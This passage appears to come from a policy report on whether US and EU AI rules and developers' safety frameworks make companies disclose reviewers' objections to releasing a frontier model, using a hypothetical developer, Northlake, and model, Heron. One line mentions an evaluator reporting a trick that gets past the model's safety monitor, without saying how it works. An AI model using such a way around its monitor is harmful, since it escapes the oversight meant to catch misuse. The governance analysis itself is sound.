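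SB 53 protects staff who warn officials or managers, but not those who take their concerns to journalists, the public or external evaluators such as METR. The company therefore decides whether staff can publish a dissent.

Within those limits, the protections are fairly strong. An employee who sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge considering a temporary remedy must take into account the chilling effect on other employees. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. A serious objection could therefore reach the board even if the chief executive had dismissed it.

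According to the same State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, so outside evaluators aren't covered. Northlake can therefore decline to invite an evaluator back without having to justify the decision under SB 53.

From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about employees' warnings. If it shows that nine reviewers warned of a danger, the public will know that serious internal disagreements exist, but not at which companies or over which models.

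### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, in *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats California's wording on outside evaluators and redactions almost exactly. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the transparency report language as borrowed from California. Northlake could therefore use the same sentence about Heron in both states.

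Confidential summaries about internal use will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The final act omits the whistleblower protections and outside audit requirement that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The new office can consider additional publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. This may be the easiest legal route to a dissent rule in the United States. The office could try to require a standard entry for unresolved objections by regulation, without a new bill. A company might challenge such a rule because the examples in the act concern other matters, such as information after an incident, though the list is not exhaustive.

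### Two new California laws on auditors

Newsom signed two more bills in September 2026 that make outside assessment more formal. Under AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029. The auditor's report must describe anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. These auditors would therefore have to include statements like METR's about its short test of o1-preview.

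However, the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from disclosing confidential information about the company except in listed circumstances. The final text dropped that ban without adding a right to publish, so the contract between auditor and company will probably determine whether the auditor can publish. AB 1405 protects the auditor's own employees if they report that the auditor broke the rules, but not if they report only that they think their firm's conclusion was too lenient.

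GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes the other law, which lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. They may charge companies market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding, which should help outsiders judge its independence. It does not have to report what it concluded about any model. No developer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

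SB 813 could still reveal some objections in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that an auditor followed a recognised standard is relevant but not decisive. A developer that cites its audit in its defence can expect the other side to ask what the auditors criticised.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Providers can meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The code is optional, but a company that does not follow it must show that it complies with the act in some other way, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models, took effect on 2 August 2026.

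Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: when the company has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, and when the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal because few organisations can do this work.

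Before putting a model on the market, the company sends a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must describe how the company decided to go ahead, including "whether and how input from independent external evaluators" informed the decision. If an evaluator had advised delaying Heron, Northlake would find it hard to describe the evaluators' input honestly without mentioning the advice. It might say only that it had considered all the evaluators' comments, and the AI Office would then have to ask for details. The requirement covers only outside evaluators, so Northlake could leave out an objection from its own safety staff.

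The code also calls for companies to include evaluators' available reports in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The AI Office may therefore read an objection in the evaluator's own words. Companies have to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

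Evaluators who test a model after its release have clearer rights. The company must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against them for publishing what they find, provided they do not deliberately disrupt the service, break data protection law, endanger the public, or use their findings as a threat.

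Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't use it to delay publication beyond 30 business days (about six weeks) after learning of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A rule for objections before release could also combine a fixed deadline with a narrow exception. The existing rule comes too late to help a customer choosing a model in its first week. It also might not stop a company from choosing a different evaluator next time, although companies must publish their selection criteria, which would make an unexplained exclusion easier to challenge.

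Under the code, one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company does not retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. The EU's general whistleblower law also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. As in California, these provisions help someone who reports a danger or a broken rule more than someone who disagrees with a judgement.

### Federal arrangements and company promises

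Congress has not passed a comparable law, and in September MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether government testers may record an objection, who would read it, or whether the company could publish a favourable result and omit an unfavourable one. Companies have also pledged in a White House accord to use independent evaluators, but they could do so without publishing the evaluators' objections.

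Of the company policies, Anthropic's gives external reviewers the most freedom. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's promise to publish risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to give reviewers a fuller private version. But Anthropic leaves it to reviewers to announce a disagreement and does not have to mention it in its own report. OpenAI promises to publish decisive context, but this need not include an objection that leadership rejected. The 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* included the aim of informing governments about serious unmitigated risks, but no promise to publish reviewers' disagreements.

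| Rule or policy | Status in December 2026 | Required information about reviews | Who receives more than the public | Must state reviewers' disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | How far the company involved outside evaluators | State emergency office (summaries on internal use) | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | State financial services office (summaries on internal use) | No, but the office could add rules |
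| AB 1405, California | Audit rules start in 2029 | Limits of the audit and gaps in access | The audited company | No |
| EU code, safety chapter | Optional way to comply with a binding law | Whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision | EU AI Office | Not to the public; implied in the report to the AI Office |
| US testing framework | Voluntary, terms unpublished | Unknown | Federal government | Unknown |
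| Anthropic's policy | Company promise | Public risk report; Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly | External reviewers, board and trust | No |
| OpenAI's framework | Company promise | Test results, reasoning and decisive context | Board committee | No |
| Google's framework (2025) | Company promise | Nothing specific to reviewers' disagreements | Governments, for serious risks | No |

SB 53 can turn some company promises into legal duties. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes under the act, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If Northlake promised in that framework to publish every unresolved objection, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the promise. Northlake could later delete the promise, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days. A more cautious company could put the promise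 in a separate policy outside the framework, so a promise's legal force can depend on which document it appears in.

### Sharing different amounts with different readers

In a 2025 note on what companies should share, METR proposed tiered disclosure, with some readers receiving more detail than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues have since worked out a detailed version for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each paper would list its safety claims, the evidence needed to check them, and how much of that evidence other people could see.

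| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, because the tests and instructions are public | An ordinary scientific claim |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | Background only, and no claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

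Under the controlled tier, the public would still get a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for any redactions, and a statement of what the panel reviewed. The restricted tier is the more original part of the proposal, because a company that keeps its evidence completely secret would have to weaken its claim. For example, Northlake could refuse to show anyone its tests of whether Heron helps people make weapons, but then it could not cite them as proof that the risk is low.

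A company might falsely claim that ordinary evidence is too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore let reviewers challenge the chosen disclosure tier, and let the confidential panel order fuller disclosure if the material turned out not to be sensitive. Their plan would directly cover few releases, since companies do not submit system cards to a conference, but a regulator or an evaluator could adopt the same principle.

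They argue that the need is greatest for the most important claims. A standard image-recognition result usually comes with code and a fixed test that anyone can run, but a claim that outside testers found a model gave no dangerous help with weapons often comes with a few paragraphs of prose. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the results behind its safety claims, although they consider this kind of disclosure the most cooperative currently available.

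Rules that set how much evidence each audience sees do not automatically set how much each audience learns about reviewers' disagreements. A confidential panel could read all the evidence and split four to three, while the public summary described only the methods and results. Publishing the split and the minority's reasons, as the biosecurity board did with the bird flu papers, would have to be a separate duty.

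### Standards that evaluators set for themselves

Evaluators could also agree among themselves what they will accept from developers. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that one condition is enough technical access for the evaluator to assess the features it is meant to test. They add that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code explains concretely what kind of access is needed in which situations. They try to fill that gap with three access levels, matching each to one of the code's meanings of "appropriate" access: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

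A shared standard could help evaluators publish dissent, because a single evaluator has little bargaining power. If METR refused to work under a publication veto, a developer could hire a less strict evaluator, but this would be harder if every respected evaluator refused. Companies would also benefit, since Charnock and colleagues expect common standards to reduce the time both sides spend negotiating terms. However, a new evaluator, or a large consultancy with other business to protect, could decline to join.

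*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar for audits, with four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The level should appear beside any disagreement so that readers know how thoroughly the auditors checked. Readers should give little weight to a finding of no problems at the lowest level and a great deal of attention to an objection at the highest.

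SB 53 requires companies to report how far they involved outside evaluators. Legislators could extend this requirement to dissenting opinions by adding "and any objection that an evaluator had not withdrawn when the model was deployed". They would need a second clause to cover internal reviewers, whose objections may be more serious.

### Should only a regulator see the objection?

Sending an objection only to a regulator avoids many of the drawbacks of publishing it. The evaluator can include the trick that gets past Heron's monitor, because attackers will not see it. Investors will not react to the objection, and rivals will not learn trade secrets from it. The regulator may also understand the objection better than the public would, and can compare it with objections to other companies' models. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for keeping filings under SB 53 confidential,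 writing that they might "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

Confidential disclosure can also protect reviewers, if the company does not see the objection. Under SB 53, an employee can report directly to the attorney general. External evaluators would need a similar right to report to a regulator without asking the developer first.

But this works only if the regulator can act on an objection. The EU's AI Office can demand more information and, in serious cases, get a model recalled. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive reports and pass some of them on, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a release. An objection that reached only that office might go unaddressed while the company kept selling the model.

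Even a powerful regulator can make mistakes or give in to political pressure, and secrecy makes both harder to notice. The FDA could reject drugs, but its confidential letters still left doctors and patients uninformed. A hospital deciding whether to use Heron can't consider an objection it has never heard of, and it might even take the regulator's silence as reassurance.

A regulator could receive the full objection while the public gets a short notice describing what it concerns and how serious the reviewer thinks it is. The regulator could confirm that the notice is a fair summary. In the rare cases where even a one-line notice would help attackers, the regulator could approve a delay, with a date on which it must either publish the notice or explain to legislators why it still cannot. Northlake could not then keep the objection secret simply by calling it dangerous.
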